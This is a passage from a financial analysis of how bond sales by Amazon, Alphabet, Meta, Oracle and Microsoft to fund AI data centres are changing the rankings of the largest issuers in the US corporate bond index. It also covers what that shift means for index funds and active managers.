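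Cortese and colleagues attribute roughly $120 billion, out of about $380 billion, to large AI-linked borrowers in 2025. That $120 billion came from Meta, Oracle, Alphabet and Amazon. It includes the Beignet debt but excludes $14 billion from Broadcom, an AI chipmaker also on the list.

The banks' share fell to 58%, but they sold $26 billion more debt than the banks on the 2024 list. The hyperscalers mostly took places from drugmakers, carmakers and other companies, whose combined debt sales within the top 15 fell from $96 billion to $40 billion. Verizon, in 2021, is the only telecoms company on any of the lists, although Cortese and colleagues describe them as showing a move from banks towards "Tech, Media & Telecom".

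### Whether easier capital rules will reduce bank borrowing

City AM gives a second reason for the hyperscalers' rise. It reports that banks are expected to borrow less because new rules let them hold less capital, but it doesn't name anyone who expects this.

This explanation is close to backwards. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, so a bank that needs less of it can return some to shareholders and borrow more instead. The FDIC discusses this possibility. However, regulators have also changed the separate requirement for long-term debt, and that change could reduce bank borrowing.

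The change was part of a leverage rule that regulators finalised in November 2025 and that took effect in April 2026. It replaced the 4.5% in the calculation above with 2.5% plus half of a bank's surcharge under the international method, which usually gives a lower surcharge than the US method. For the average bank, this comes to about 3.3% of leverage exposure, or $75 billion. The risk-based calculation gives a higher requirement of $84 billion, which now applies, so the bank needs $17 billion less long-term debt than before. For all eight banks together, the requirement falls 16%, from $809 billion to $677 billion.

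The table lists this rule alongside the other changes of 2025 and 2026. The capital estimate for the leverage rule comes from *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards* (Aiken, Hewko and colleagues, 2025). The other capital estimates come from *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026). They date from March 2026, when none of those three changes was final.

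| Change | Status in early December 2026 | Required capital at the largest banks | Required long-term debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage rule | In force since April 2026 | Down less than 2% | Down $132bn |
| Stress tests | Final since September 2026 | Down about 2.4% | No direct effect |
| Surcharge | Proposed | Down 3.8% | Down by up to about $23bn |
| Basel III (international capital standards) | Proposed | Up 1.4% | Possibly up slightly |

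The Federal Reserve (2026) finalised its stress-test changes on 30 September. Stress tests estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession and help set its capital requirement, but the debt formula does not use them.

In its March proposal, the Federal Reserve estimated that the average surcharge would fall from 2.7% to 2.3% and the eight banks' total by $23 billion, so the debt requirement could fall by up to the same amount. Michelle Bowman, who leads bank supervision at the Fed, told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Fed to finalise the surcharge and Basel III rules shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The old surcharges apply until then. For six US banks, they are higher than the international surcharges, according to Walker's *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (2026).

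The surcharge proposal would help banks with relatively few risk-weighted assets more than others, because it changes how the Federal Reserve measures reliance on short-term funding. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley support this change, while JPMorgan and Bank of America have objected to it. The effect on Goldman matters for Apollo's ranking because Alphabet has to pass Goldman to enter the top ten.

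The Federal Reserve expects the banks to reduce their long-term debt by less than the $132 billion cut in required debt, because some of them use the debt to fund ordinary business and because it is cheaper than capital for meeting the combined requirement. That combined requirement didn't change for five of the eight banks. Unless those five hold more than they need to meet it, they would have to replace any bonds they retired with an equal amount of capital.

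Even the full reduction would have a limited effect on the ranking. If Goldman ended the four years with $17 billion less debt than under Apollo's rule, Alphabet would need to fund about 16% of its capex with bonds to match Goldman, instead of about 19%.

The rule could matter more as banks grow. Before the change, every extra dollar of assets, however safe, added 4.5 cents to a bank's required debt. For six of the eight banks, the risk-based calculation now sets the requirement, and the Treasury bonds they hold as investments add nothing to it. According to the FDIC, the eight banks' assets grew by almost 50% from 2015 to 2024, but their risk-weighted assets by only about 15%. If that pattern continued, required debt would grow by less than 2% a year.

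Forecasts of bank borrowing don't show a sharp fall. Apollo's lists show the six largest US banks borrowing $167 billion in 2025 and an average of $156 billion a year from 2021 to 2025. The true average is somewhat higher, because the lists omit a bank in any year when it was outside the top 15. BofA forecasts $157 billion a year, which would be a return to about the usual level.

### How fast the rest of the index has grown

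Bloomberg's index is a more direct test of Apollo's 5%. According to Bloomberg's Nick Gendron in Chief Investment Officer's *AI Debt Issuance Taking Up More Room in Bond Indexes*, the index's market value grew by 10.3% between the end of 2024 and August 2026, its banking sector by 6.1% and its technology sector by 27.8%. Over 20 months, that is about 6% a year for the index, 3.6% for banks and 16% for technology.

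Apollo's 5% applies to everyone except the hyperscalers, so the growth of the whole index is the wrong comparison. The article puts the index at $7.5 trillion and its technology sector at $805 billion. Without technology, the index grew by about 8.5%, or 5% a year, which is exactly Apollo's figure. The match is partly luck, since the technology sector includes many companies besides the hyperscalers. (Apollo probably used a different index too, as $7.5 trillion is too small to fit its table.)

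For banks, though, 5% looks too high. The article gives $1.65 trillion as the value of technology bonds, but this must be the banking figure, because it also describes technology as about half the size of banking. On that basis, the value of bank bonds rose by about $95 billion in the 20 months. Unless higher bond prices explain the increase, banks as a group were still adding debt, but more slowly than Apollo assumed. Most of the period came before the leverage rule took effect in April 2026, so the figures are little help in judging whether the rule has reduced bank borrowing.

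The sector also includes many banks far outside the top ten, and Goldman may not follow the average. If Goldman's debt did grow at the average 3.6% a year instead of 5%, Alphabet would have to fund about 17.5% of its capex with bonds to pass Goldman, which is further below Apollo's 20% than the share needed at 5% growth.

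## How far borrowing in 2026 bears the forecast out

By early December 2026 the five hyperscalers had sold about $208 billion of dollar bonds in the year, almost 40% of the four-year total in Apollo's table. Analysts have also raised their capex forecasts so much that a funding share well below 20% would now put all five in the top ten. The forecast looks considerably more likely to prove right than it did in January. It could still fail if Microsoft, which doesn't need to borrow, or Oracle, which has promised to limit its fundraising, borrows too little.

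### Why the companies turned to bonds

For years the five paid for most of their investment with the cash their businesses produced. Most of them could no longer do so because capex grew much faster than that cash. The fund manager Vanguard puts their combined capex at $97 billion in 2020, $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, according to Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. At the end of July 2026, the analysts' consensus for the year was $777 billion. By October it was $892 billion, according to *The macro implications of the AI investment boom*, a set of Apollo slides by Slok, van Steenis and colleagues (2026).

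Matt Brill, who runs North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, writes in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) that the hyperscalers' EBITDA has grown by $323 billion since the end of 2024. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, a rough measure of the cash a business brings in before it invests. Yearly capex has risen by at least $536 billion since 2024. The companies had spare cash in 2024, so at first the gap between the two increases only used that up.

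By the third quarter of 2026, capex exceeded operating cash flow at both Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's free cash flow, the difference between the two, was minus $9.07 billion for the quarter (Azhar, 2026, *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says*). Meta's was minus $2.12 billion, its first negative figure in more than a decade (정, 2026, *메타, 미·유럽서 잇따라 회사채 발행⋯34조원 조달*). In late 2025, BofA's strategists had thought that Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft could all pay for their capex out of operating cash flow. A year later, only Microsoft still could. It expects positive free cash flow for its financial year to June 2027, and Azhar describes all the other hyperscalers as burning cash.

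Microsoft borrowed anyway, selling $25 billion of bonds on 29 October. The day before, its finance chief, Amy Hood, had told investors that the company would seek outside funding when the terms were attractive, to preserve its cash flow and flexibility.

### Sales by company

Before 2025 the five borrowed little for their size. By Vanguard's count, their yearly borrowing fell from $50 billion in 2020 to $17 billion in 2023, then rose to $20 billion in 2024. It averaged about $35 billion over those five years, though BofA puts the average at $28 billion. The five accounted for 2% of US investment-grade bond sales in 2024, 6% in 2025 and 11% in the first seven months of 2026.

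BofA puts the 2025 total at $121 billion, and Vanguard puts it at $93.3 billion. The difference is almost exactly Beignet's $27.3 billion, so Vanguard's figure is the right one to compare with an index ranking.

The table below separates dollar bonds from bonds in other currencies, which the US index leaves out. The second column comes from the Goldman Sachs list that Apollo reprinted, without Beignet. The third and last columns add later sales to Brill's figures.

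| Company | Dollar bonds, 2025 | Dollar bonds, 2026 (Brill) | Dollar bonds sold from 29 October | Dollar bonds, 2026 to early December | Other currencies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $15.0bn | $63bn | none | $63bn | $36bn |
| Alphabet | $22.5bn | $45bn | none | $45bn | $35bn or more |
| Meta | $30.0bn | $25bn | $15bn | $40bn | about $10bn |
| Oracle | $25.8bn | $25bn | $10bn | $35bn | none in Brill's count |
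| Microsoft | none | none | $25bn | $25bn | none in Brill's count |
| All five | $93.3bn | $158bn | $50bn | $208bn | about $81bn |

Brill published on 30 November, but his figures must stop about a month earlier, since he writes that Microsoft had issued no debt in 2026. The published counts agree closely when they cover the same period. Vanguard counted $132 billion of borrowing by the five companies as of 31 July. Alphabet sold another $25 billion of debt in August and Microsoft sold $25 billion in October, which brings the total to $182 billion. *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026) gives the same total for US markets as of 30 October. Adding Microsoft's $25 billion to Brill's $158 billion gives $183 billion.

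Oracle and Meta followed within days. On 2 November Oracle raised $20 billion, half of it from new shares and the rest from bonds paying between 7% and 8.65%, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026) reports that Meta sold $15 billion of dollar bonds on 3 November. The next day Meta sold its first euro bonds, worth €9 billion.

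Amazon has borrowed the most. It sold $37 billion of dollar bonds and €14.5 billion of euro bonds in March, and at least $25 billion more in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn*). In June it also raised C$14 billion in the largest Canadian dollar bond sale ever (Stanciuc, 2026, *Amazon raises C$14 billion in record Canadian dollar bond sale*). In September it raised £4.25 billion in its first sterling bond sale (Sunil, 2026, *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first-ever sterling bond sale*). The euro, Canadian dollar and sterling sales total about $33 billion, most of Brill's $36 billion.

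Alphabet held the Canadian record until Amazon broke it. In November, Alphabet offered its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars, with early orders of about $5 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026). Brill's figure of $35 billion probably predates these bonds, so Alphabet's total in other currencies is likely somewhat higher.

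Together, the five raised about 28% of the money from bonds in other currencies, close to the quarter that BofA had expected. Much of that was in European currencies. Apollo's *Europe Is Financing the US AI Buildout* puts hyperscaler bonds in those currencies at $48 billion by early October, more than triple the total for all of 2025.

Investment-grade indices leave out convertible bonds, so Amazon's latest deal doesn't add to its weight in them and counts neither for nor against the forecast. On 1 December Amazon priced $13 billion of convertibles, which holders can exchange for its shares at about $341 each, 30% above that day's price. Because of that option, Amazon pays only 0.75% interest, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale*.

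Larger totals in the press cover more borrowers. According to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026), Bloomberg reported in late October that big US technology companies had borrowed $387 billion since the start of 2025, and that hyperscalers and data-centre developers together had borrowed more than $313 billion in 2026. The five companies' bonds in all currencies, plus Beignet's, account for roughly $365 billion of the first figure. The second figure includes developers that are not in Apollo's calculation.

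### How the forecasts for 2026 turned out

Most forecasters underestimated the year, though they were counting different things.

| Forecaster | What the forecast counts | Forecast for 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's rule | Index bonds of the five | $116bn | $208bn |
| BofA | Borrowing by the five | about $140bn | $208bn in dollars, about $290bn in all |
| Morgan Stanley | Investment-grade bonds of hyperscalers and related businesses | about $400bn | about $370bn on a similar count |
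| Barclays | All US corporate bonds | $2.46tn | $1.9tn by the end of August |

BofA did allow for the possibility of more than $300 billion. Barclays expected total bond sales to grow by 11.8% in 2026 and, according to Tiger Brokers, named hyperscaler capex as the biggest reason its forecast might prove too low. Sales grew by 29.8% in the first eight months, according to SIFMA data that Brill cites, although takeovers as well as AI contributed to the growth.

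Morgan Stanley's forecast has held up best. The $370 billion in the table is Bloomberg's $313 billion plus the Microsoft, Oracle and Meta sales that followed shortly after. That total may include some developers' junk bonds, which Morgan Stanley would not have counted. Totals depend heavily on which debt is counted. Chief Investment Officer found industry estimates of AI-related debt for 2026 ranging from $300 billion to $570 billion, and these include debt from chipmakers and utilities.

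Applying Apollo's 20% to the October consensus of $1,131 billion for 2027 gives $226 billion of bonds from the five. Brill expects their combined free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion that year. Bond sales of that size would roughly cover the shortfall, before dividends and share buybacks.

### Was 20% the right funding share?

By Brill's figures, the five companies paid for about 18% of their 2026 capex with dollar bonds ($158 billion out of $892 billion), slightly less than the 20% Apollo assumed. Including the sales from 29 October onwards raises the share to 23%, or to 27% if capex is closer to the July consensus of $777 billion. Apollo's assumption looked cautious for the group in January, and so far it has been.

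The companies still differ widely in how much of their capex their dollar bonds cover. Meta's cover about 29% of the $135 billion to $145 billion it expects to spend in 2026, and Amazon's cover about the same share of the $220 billion it planned in July. Microsoft's $25 billion of dollar bonds covers about 15% of the roughly $170 billion it expects to spend in its financial year.

Apollo's rule depends on the dollar amount of debt, though, and capex has grown so much that borrowing even a small share of it now adds a lot of debt. The next table compares 2026 bond sales with the four years of borrowing in Apollo's January calculation. The last column is based on the assumption that Goldman Sachs, 11th in that calculation, ends 2029 with $135.5 billion of bonds in the index, the middle of the range that fits Apollo's table.

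| Company | New bonds in Apollo's table, 2026–2029 | Dollar bonds sold in 2026 | Share of the four-year total | Further net borrowing needed to match Goldman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $129.2bn | $63bn | 49% | $6bn |
| Alphabet | $113.2bn | $45bn | 40% | $62bn |
| Meta | $109.0bn | $40bn | 37% | $38.5bn |
| Oracle | $52.0bn | $35bn | 67% | $5.5bn |
| Microsoft | $130.2bn | $25bn | 19% | $72.5bn |
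| All five | $533.6bn | $208bn | 39% | $184.5bn |

The five therefore need another $185 billion or so over three years, plus enough to replace the bonds they repay. If they repay debt at the rate the OECD found for non-financial companies worldwide, 24% in three years, they would need to replace almost $120 billion. The total is about $100 billion a year, half of what they sold in 2026. Alphabet's $62 billion looks easy to raise. It plans to sell bonds in the US market twice a year, according to *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out* (Dina, 2026), and two sales a year, each half the size of August's, would more than cover that amount.

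### Where the five rank now

Bloomberg's Nick Gendron told *Chief Investment Officer* that in August 2026 Amazon was the fifth-largest issuer in the Bloomberg US Corporate index, with a weight of 1.4%, and Oracle was eighth, with 1.3%. Amazon was 15th in Apollo's table in December 2025. Apollo may have used a different index, but that could explain only a small part of Amazon's ten-place rise.

Gendron did not rank the other three companies. Their positions can be estimated by adding the dollar bonds they sold in 2026 to those they had in the index at the start of the year. The estimate assumes, as before, that the index was worth $9.5 trillion in December 2025 and that everyone else's bonds grew 5%. It ignores repayments and price changes.

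| Company | Rank, Dec 2025 | Estimated index bonds, early Dec 2026 | Estimated weight | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 15 | $130bn | 1.3% | 5 (August, Bloomberg) |
| Oracle | 7 | $130bn | 1.3% | 8 (August, Bloomberg) |
| Meta | 17 | $97bn | 1.0% | 9 or 10 (estimate) |
| Alphabet | 67 | $74bn | 0.7% | about 15 (estimate) |
| Microsoft | 42 | $63bn | 0.6% | about 17 (estimate) |

So three of the five are probably in the top ten already. Meta's place is the least certain. It is about level with AT&T and only slightly ahead of HSBC and Verizon, so a large debt sale by any of them could push it down a place. The estimate of Meta's debt is about right. Reuters reported that Meta's total debt was $83.7 billion at the end of September, and the same method gives $82 billion for that date.

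Apollo's Slok writes that the group's combined weight in the index rose from 2.7% in July 2025 to 4.8% by August 2026. The January table projected a rise from 3.0% to 6.8% over four years of borrowing, and almost half of that rise happened in the first eight months. New bonds explain most of the increase over those months, since the $157 billion that the five had sold by August equals about 1.6 percentage points of the index. The estimates in the table are probably slightly low, because the same method gives a combined weight of only about 4.5% for August.

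### Apollo's calculation with the newer capex forecasts

Apollo's January calculation used capex of $2.67 trillion for 2026 to 2029. The October slides give $892 billion for 2026 and $1.131 trillion for 2027. The consensus in Vanguard's July figures is $1.19 trillion for 2028 and $1.15 trillion for 2029. These add up to $4.36 trillion, 64% more than the January figure.

To divide this total among the companies, the calculation here assumes that each has the same share as in January, and keeps everything else as Apollo had it. The slides include a breakdown, but it is hard to reconcile with what the companies say. If the breakdown follows the order of the legend, for example, Meta would spend $180 billion in 2026, far above its own guidance.

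Alphabet, for instance, gets 21.2% of $4.36 trillion, or about $926 billion. A fifth of that is $185 billion. Adding the $28.5 billion Alphabet started with makes $214 billion, or 1.7% of an index that has grown to $12.36 trillion.

| Issuer | Rank, January calculation | Weight, January calculation | Rank, newer capex | Weight, newer capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 | 1.6% | 1 | 2.2% |
| Microsoft | 6 | 1.4% | 2 | 2.0% |
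| Meta | 5 | 1.4% | 3 | 1.9% |
| JPMorgan | 1 | 1.8% | 4 | 1.8% |
| Alphabet | 8 | 1.2% | 5 | 1.7% |
| Bank of America | 2 | 1.6% | 6 | 1.6% |
| Morgan Stanley | 4 | 1.5% | 7 | 1.5% |
| Oracle | 7 | 1.2% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Citigroup | 9 | 1.2% | 9 | 1.1% |
| Wells Fargo | 10 | 1.2% | 10 | 1.1% |
| Goldman Sachs | 11 | 1.1% | 11 | 1.1% |

The same ten companies make the list, but three hyperscalers now rank above JPMorgan. City AM's January claim that technology companies were on track to become the dominant force in the market would be easier to defend with these numbers. The five hyperscalers have a combined weight of 9.4%, so Apollo's August estimate of nearly 10% by 2030 is about what its January rule gives with updated capex.

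The forecast now has more room for error. With the newer capex figures, Alphabet needs a funding share of between 11% and 12% to stay ahead of Goldman, down from about 19% in January, and the other four need less. Even if a quarter of the 20% were in foreign currencies, which would have kept Alphabet out on the January figures, all five would now make the top ten, with a combined weight of 7.7%. Faster borrowing by banks is also less of a threat, since Goldman's bonds would have to grow by 12% or 13% a year to overtake Oracle, the lowest-ranked of the five.

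Microsoft's second place is the least believable ranking in the table. To reach it, Microsoft would have to sell $213 billion of bonds in four years, and it sold $25 billion in the first.

### If Microsoft or Oracle drops out

Apollo's forecast will be right only if all five hyperscalers are among the ten largest borrowers by 2030. Even if Amazon borrowed twice as much as expected, it would fill only one place, so the count would fall to four if one of the others missed the top ten.

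Microsoft has now borrowed, so the case in which it never does no longer applies, but it could still stop after one bond sale. It would then have $63 billion of debt, a weight of 0.5%, and Goldman would take tenth place. The other four hyperscalers would stay in the top ten, and the hyperscalers' combined weight would be 8.0% instead of 9.4%.

This is a real possibility, because Microsoft has the most cash and the least need to borrow. But to match Goldman, it would need to borrow only about $24 billion a year for three more years, roughly one sale a year like October's, plus enough to cover repayments. Its bond sales of $19.75 billion in 2016 and $17 billion in 2017 helped pay for one acquisition, LinkedIn, and it then stayed out of the US market for nine years. The October sale pays for spending that Microsoft expects to accelerate, so a second long absence seems less likely.

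Oracle could leave the top ten through a downgrade. If its rating fell below investment grade, all of its bonds would drop out of the index, however much it had borrowed. On the newer capex figures, the index would lose Oracle's $180 billion, Goldman would again come tenth, and the four remaining hyperscalers would have a combined weight of 8.0%. If Microsoft also stopped borrowing, only three hyperscalers would be left in the top ten, and AT&T would probably take the other free place.

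Oracle might also miss the top ten even if it keeps its rating. In late October it promised investors a hard cap on new fundraising through 2030, and five days later it reached the cap with the $20 billion sale of shares and bonds (Ehsan, 2026, *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit*). If Oracle keeps its word and only replaces bonds as they fall due, it would end 2029 with about $130 billion in the index, against $133 billion to $138 billion for Goldman. This is too close to call because Oracle's starting weight is rounded. If Goldman's bonds grew at the 3.6% a year that Gendron's figures imply for the banking sector, instead of 5%, Goldman would have about $128 billion and Oracle would probably keep its place.

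In January, only one hyperscaler was already among the ten largest borrowers, which made it the most likely to be there in 2030. It is now one of the two most likely to miss the top ten.

### What could slow the borrowing

Brill expects free cash flow to improve after 2027 and turn positive by 2029, as capex levels off and earnings keep growing. Borrowing needs could therefore start to fall in 2028. Consensus forecasts also show capex nearly flat from 2028 to 2030.

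A slowdown at that point would leave most of the rise in place, because bonds stay in the index until they are within a year of repayment. But it could keep Alphabet and Microsoft out of the top ten. If all five companies sold the same amount of dollar bonds in 2027 as in 2026 and then only refinanced, Alphabet would end up about $17 billion short of Goldman and Microsoft about $48 billion short.

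Selling shares is another way to pay for data centres. In October Meta offered $22.5 billion of ordinary shares, using forward agreements that let it collect the money later, along with preferred stock that will convert into ordinary shares. The whole plan could raise $97.5 billion, according to Reuters. That would be more than twice what Meta raised from dollar bonds in 2026. So far the share sales have not replaced borrowing. Meta sold about $25 billion of bonds in two currencies within days of expanding the plan. But Meta would need to borrow less than $40 billion more to match Goldman, and the plan could raise enough for it to choose not to.

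Amazon's convertible bonds also raise money outside the index, and Amazon may use some of it to repay other debt, according to Morningstar's *Amazon Proposes $13 Billion Debt Offering* (2026). This makes little difference to Amazon's rank because the company has already sold nearly all the bonds it needs.

The companies could also cut capex, but if they kept paying for 20% of it with dollar bonds, the cut would have to be very deep to change the result. Alphabet's and Microsoft's capex from 2027 to 2029 could come in more than 55% below the consensus, and both companies would still match Goldman, before repayments. Analysts have recently been wrong by about as much in the other direction. In September 2025 they expected the five to spend $495 billion in 2027, and by October 2026 they expected $1,131 billion, as Slok and colleagues show, so a 56% cut would only return the 2027 figure to the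 earlier forecast.

The funding share would probably fall below 20% after a cut like that, because lower capex would leave the companies with more cash and less reason to sell bonds. Microsoft, whose cash flow is positive even at today's spending, would likely be the first to stop.

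## What the change does to bond indices and index funds

In Apollo's January table, the five hyperscalers rise from 3.0% of the index to 6.8%, which is still a small part of the market. An investor with $10,000 in a fund that tracks the index would have $680 in the five companies' bonds, up from $300. The ten largest issuers together rise only from 12.6% to 14.1%, because the hyperscalers mostly replace companies that were almost as large.

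The newer capex forecasts raise these figures to 9.4% for the five hyperscalers and about 16.5% for the top ten. The hyperscalers' share would still be only slightly larger than that of the six largest US banks, which made up 8.8% of the index in December 2025.

The US stock market is far more concentrated than the bond market. Versey (2026), in *AI boom highlights a flawed bond market*, puts the ten largest companies at roughly 39% of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies' shares. The Star's *Stock market concentration* (2026) gives 37.5% for a similar index, MSCI USA. Four of the five hyperscalers (all but Oracle), together with Apple, Broadcom and Nvidia, make up 28% of the S&P 500, according to *Passive investing and Big Tech*. The hyperscalers' share must be lower, but it is almost certainly well above their share of the bond index. This is because stock indices weight companies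 by market value while bond indices weight them by debt, and these companies became very valuable while borrowing little.

Damien Hill, who helps manage a bond fund at BNY, told Hawker that bonds were "nowhere near" as concentrated as shares but might become so if the hyperscalers kept borrowing at their 2026 pace. That looks unlikely this decade, because even if the five hyperscalers paid for half of the capex in the newer forecasts with index bonds, the ten largest borrowers would make up only about 24% of the index at the end of 2029.

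### Why published shares run from 5% to 35%

The table below compares the main measures of AI's share of the bond market. The hyperscaler figures come from bfinance, an investment consultancy, and the AA figures from MetLife Investment Management. Altaf Kassam cited both in a Reuters column, which Hedgeweek's *AI debt boom raises concentration risks for passive bond investors* summarises. The technology figures are derived from Bloomberg data in Chief Investment Officer.

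| What the figure counts | Index | Earlier share | Recent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers, by market value | Bloomberg US Corporate | 2.67% (end of 2024) | 4.85% (late 2026) |
| Five hyperscalers, by interest-rate risk | Bloomberg US Corporate | 3.6% (end of 2024) | 6.3% (late 2026) |
| Technology sector, by market value | Bloomberg US Corporate | 9.3% (end of 2024) | 10.7% (August 2026) |
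| AI and data-centre issuers | JPMorgan US Liquid | | 14.5% (January 2026) |
| AI-linked issuers | Bloomberg AA corporate | 0.6% (2020) | 34.6% (2026) |

The first row is the closest to Apollo's measure. SEI's *Big tech’s AI debt and “the bums problem”* gives an intermediate figure of 3.52%, up 0.81 percentage points in a year, and calls the increase marginal. The share has since risen by more than that. The 4.85% figure is probably out of date, because it is almost the same as the 4.8% Slok gave in August, and the five companies have sold $50 billion of dollar bonds since 29 October. Adding those bonds to Bloomberg's $7.5 trillion index would bring the share to about 5.5%.

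The hyperscalers' bonds have an average duration of 8.4 years, against 6.4 for the index, so they lose more when yields rise. Their share of the index's interest-rate risk is their weight times their duration, divided by the index's duration, which gives 4.85% × 8.4 ÷ 6.4, or 6.4%. This matches bfinance's 6.3%, allowing for rounding. The same calculation in reverse shows that their duration was about 35% above the index's at the end of 2024 and is about 30% above it now. Their share of the risk has therefore grown because they owe more, not because their bonds have become longer.

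The hyperscalers' share is largest among the longest bonds. TwentyFour Asset Management finds that 31.2% of their debt matures in more than 26 years, compared with 13.0% for the ICE BofA index. With a total weight of about 4.5%, the five companies would account for almost 11% of the index's bonds of that length. BNY's *Hyperscaler credit* puts them at one third of new issuance of 30 years and longer. For an insurer that buys only long bonds, hyperscalers therefore make up much more of the available debt than their overall index weight implies.

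Duration also indicates how much an index fund could lose if investors turned against these companies in particular. Spread duration measures a bond's sensitivity to its own spread, and for ordinary bonds it is close to normal duration. CIBC Private Wealth's *Hyperscaler debt and financial market impact* lists the hyperscalers among the largest contributors to spread duration in the US corporate index. If the five companies' spreads widened by one percentage point and nothing else changed, the index would lose about 0.4% (their 4.85% weight × their duration of 8.4 × 1%). At a weight of 9.4%, it would lose about 0.8%. By comparison, a 30% fall in the seven AI companies that make up 28% of the S&P 500 would take more than 8% off that index.

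JPMorgan expects its broad count to exceed 20% by 2030. Christian Hantel of the fund manager Vontobel forecasts a similar share, 15% to 20% of most corporate bond indices, based on about $1.5 trillion of AI-related bond sales over five years, Quartz reports. These figures are useful for judging what would happen if AI spending fell, but they are easy to confuse with Versey's figure for the technology sector, which is 14% of the US investment-grade market, up from 7% a decade ago. That sector includes software companies with no large data centres but not the utilities that power data centres.

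The AA figure is high because few companies have AA ratings. Quartz listed Alphabet at AA+ and Meta and Amazon at AA- in May 2026, so a large bond sale by any of the three affects an AA index much more than the whole market. Upgrades may explain part of the rise since 2020, because a company's existing bonds enter the AA index when its rating rises to AA, even if it borrows nothing more. The 34.6% figure matters most to pension funds, which use AA yields to value what they owe their members. An ordinary corporate bond fund also holds bonds with other ratings, so the figure doesn't describe its holdings.

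Many investors have even less exposure, because they hold a fund that tracks the whole US bond market, including government bonds and mortgages. Corporate bonds are 24% of the Bloomberg Aggregate index, the usual benchmark for such funds. Gillum, in *AI's New Frontier*, puts the technology sector at less than 2.5% of the index. Based on bfinance's figure, the five hyperscalers would be about 1.2% of it.

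### How index funds come to own more of the debt

When Amazon sells a bond that meets the entry rules, the index publisher adds it at the next rebalancing, which Mellon says happens monthly or quarterly. An index fund then buys the bond with money from new investors, interest payments, and the proceeds of bonds that have left the index. If that isn't enough, it sells some of its other holdings. SEI notes that critics call this automatic buying from heavy borrowers the "bums problem".

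Each index fund buys the same fraction of a new bond as it holds of the whole index. The two main funds tracking the Bloomberg US Corporate index are exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares. Together they have $3.79 billion, or 0.05% of the index, according to Chief Investment Officer. If Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds, the two funds would need to buy about $13 million. Much more money follows other indices that contain the same bonds, but the same calculation applies. If index funds together owned a tenth of the market, they would buy a tenth of every new bond at whatever price it sold for, and the rest would have to go to investors who could refuse to buy.

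Versey, who runs the British fund manager Aviva Investors, thinks the process could reinforce itself. New bonds raise a company's weight in the index, which forces index funds to buy, and their buying keeps yields low enough for the company to borrow more. Versey cites the US shale boom of the 2010s, which energy companies financed largely with debt, as a precedent. In Versey's account, spreads stayed low for too long because index funds kept buying the new bonds as the energy sector's weight grew. When the cycle turned, the losses were severe and fell mostly on that sector.

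The first half of the argument simply describes how index funds work, but the second half, that their buying makes borrowing cheaper, is harder to see in this market. In Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*, John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, says that hyperscaler spreads have been wide while most other investment-grade spreads have stayed tight. If index funds were lowering the companies' borrowing costs, the effect was too small to keep their spreads tight. Queen also doubts that a company expecting returns of 30% to 50% on AI would care about an extra half or full percentage point on its bonds. If he is right, higher yields would do little to slow the borrowing even in a market without index funds.

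Stodden and Dignacco, of the fund manager T. Rowe Price, compare the hyperscalers to the banks after the 2008–09 financial crisis. Large banks issued so many bonds to rebuild their finances that financial companies became the largest sector in the main investment-grade indices. The new supply pushed spreads up, and investors who studied individual banks could find cheap bonds from sound ones. This is probably a better comparison than shale, because the hyperscalers' main businesses, like those of the banks that survived, don't depend on the price of one commodity. Versey concedes much of this, writing that Big Tech "may not make its money back, but it will survive."

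Versey, SEI and many of the other critics also sell actively managed funds, in which managers choose the bonds. So does Rathbones, a British investment firm that surveyed people who select funds for clients. Portfolio Adviser's *Fund selectors concerned about ‘blindspot’ amid AI hyper-scaler bond bonanza* reports that 48% of those surveyed mentioned the bias of index-tracking bond funds towards heavy borrowers. Only 5% said they knew how active managers had performed against index funds, which an investor would need to know before switching.

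### What a manager risks by staying out

Active managers can refuse to buy hyperscaler bonds, but clients judge most of them against a benchmark index. For those managers, owning none is a bet against 4.85% of the index.

If the five companies' spreads then narrow by half a percentage point while all other spreads stay the same, their bonds gain 8.4 × 0.5%, or 4.2%, and the manager misses about 0.2 percentage points of return. That is more than a quarter of the extra yield the index offered over Treasuries for a year at the low point of 2025, which was 0.72 points. If the companies' weight were 9.4%, the manager would miss about 0.4 points. The manager also gives up the higher yield on the companies' bonds for as long as the bet lasts.

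If the spreads widen by half a point instead, the manager beats the index by the same amount. But a manager who trails the index can lose clients, which usually doesn't happen when the manager's bonds fall along with the index. A manager who dislikes the bonds may therefore hold 3% or 4% instead of none, and must buy more as their index weight rises to keep the bet the same size. Benchmarks can thus create demand for hyperscaler bonds well beyond index funds, although a manager can still wait for a better price or choose Alphabet over Oracle.

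The funds seem to be working normally for now. Karen Veraa-Perry of BlackRock told the publication Chief Investment Officer that the heavy borrowing had not affected how the firm runs its bond index funds, and that the funds were closely tracking the value of their holdings. Brian Barnhurst, head of credit research at PGIM Fixed Income, thinks buyers of these funds consider the rapid growth in AI debt but find the yields attractive enough.

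### Is it all one trade on AI?

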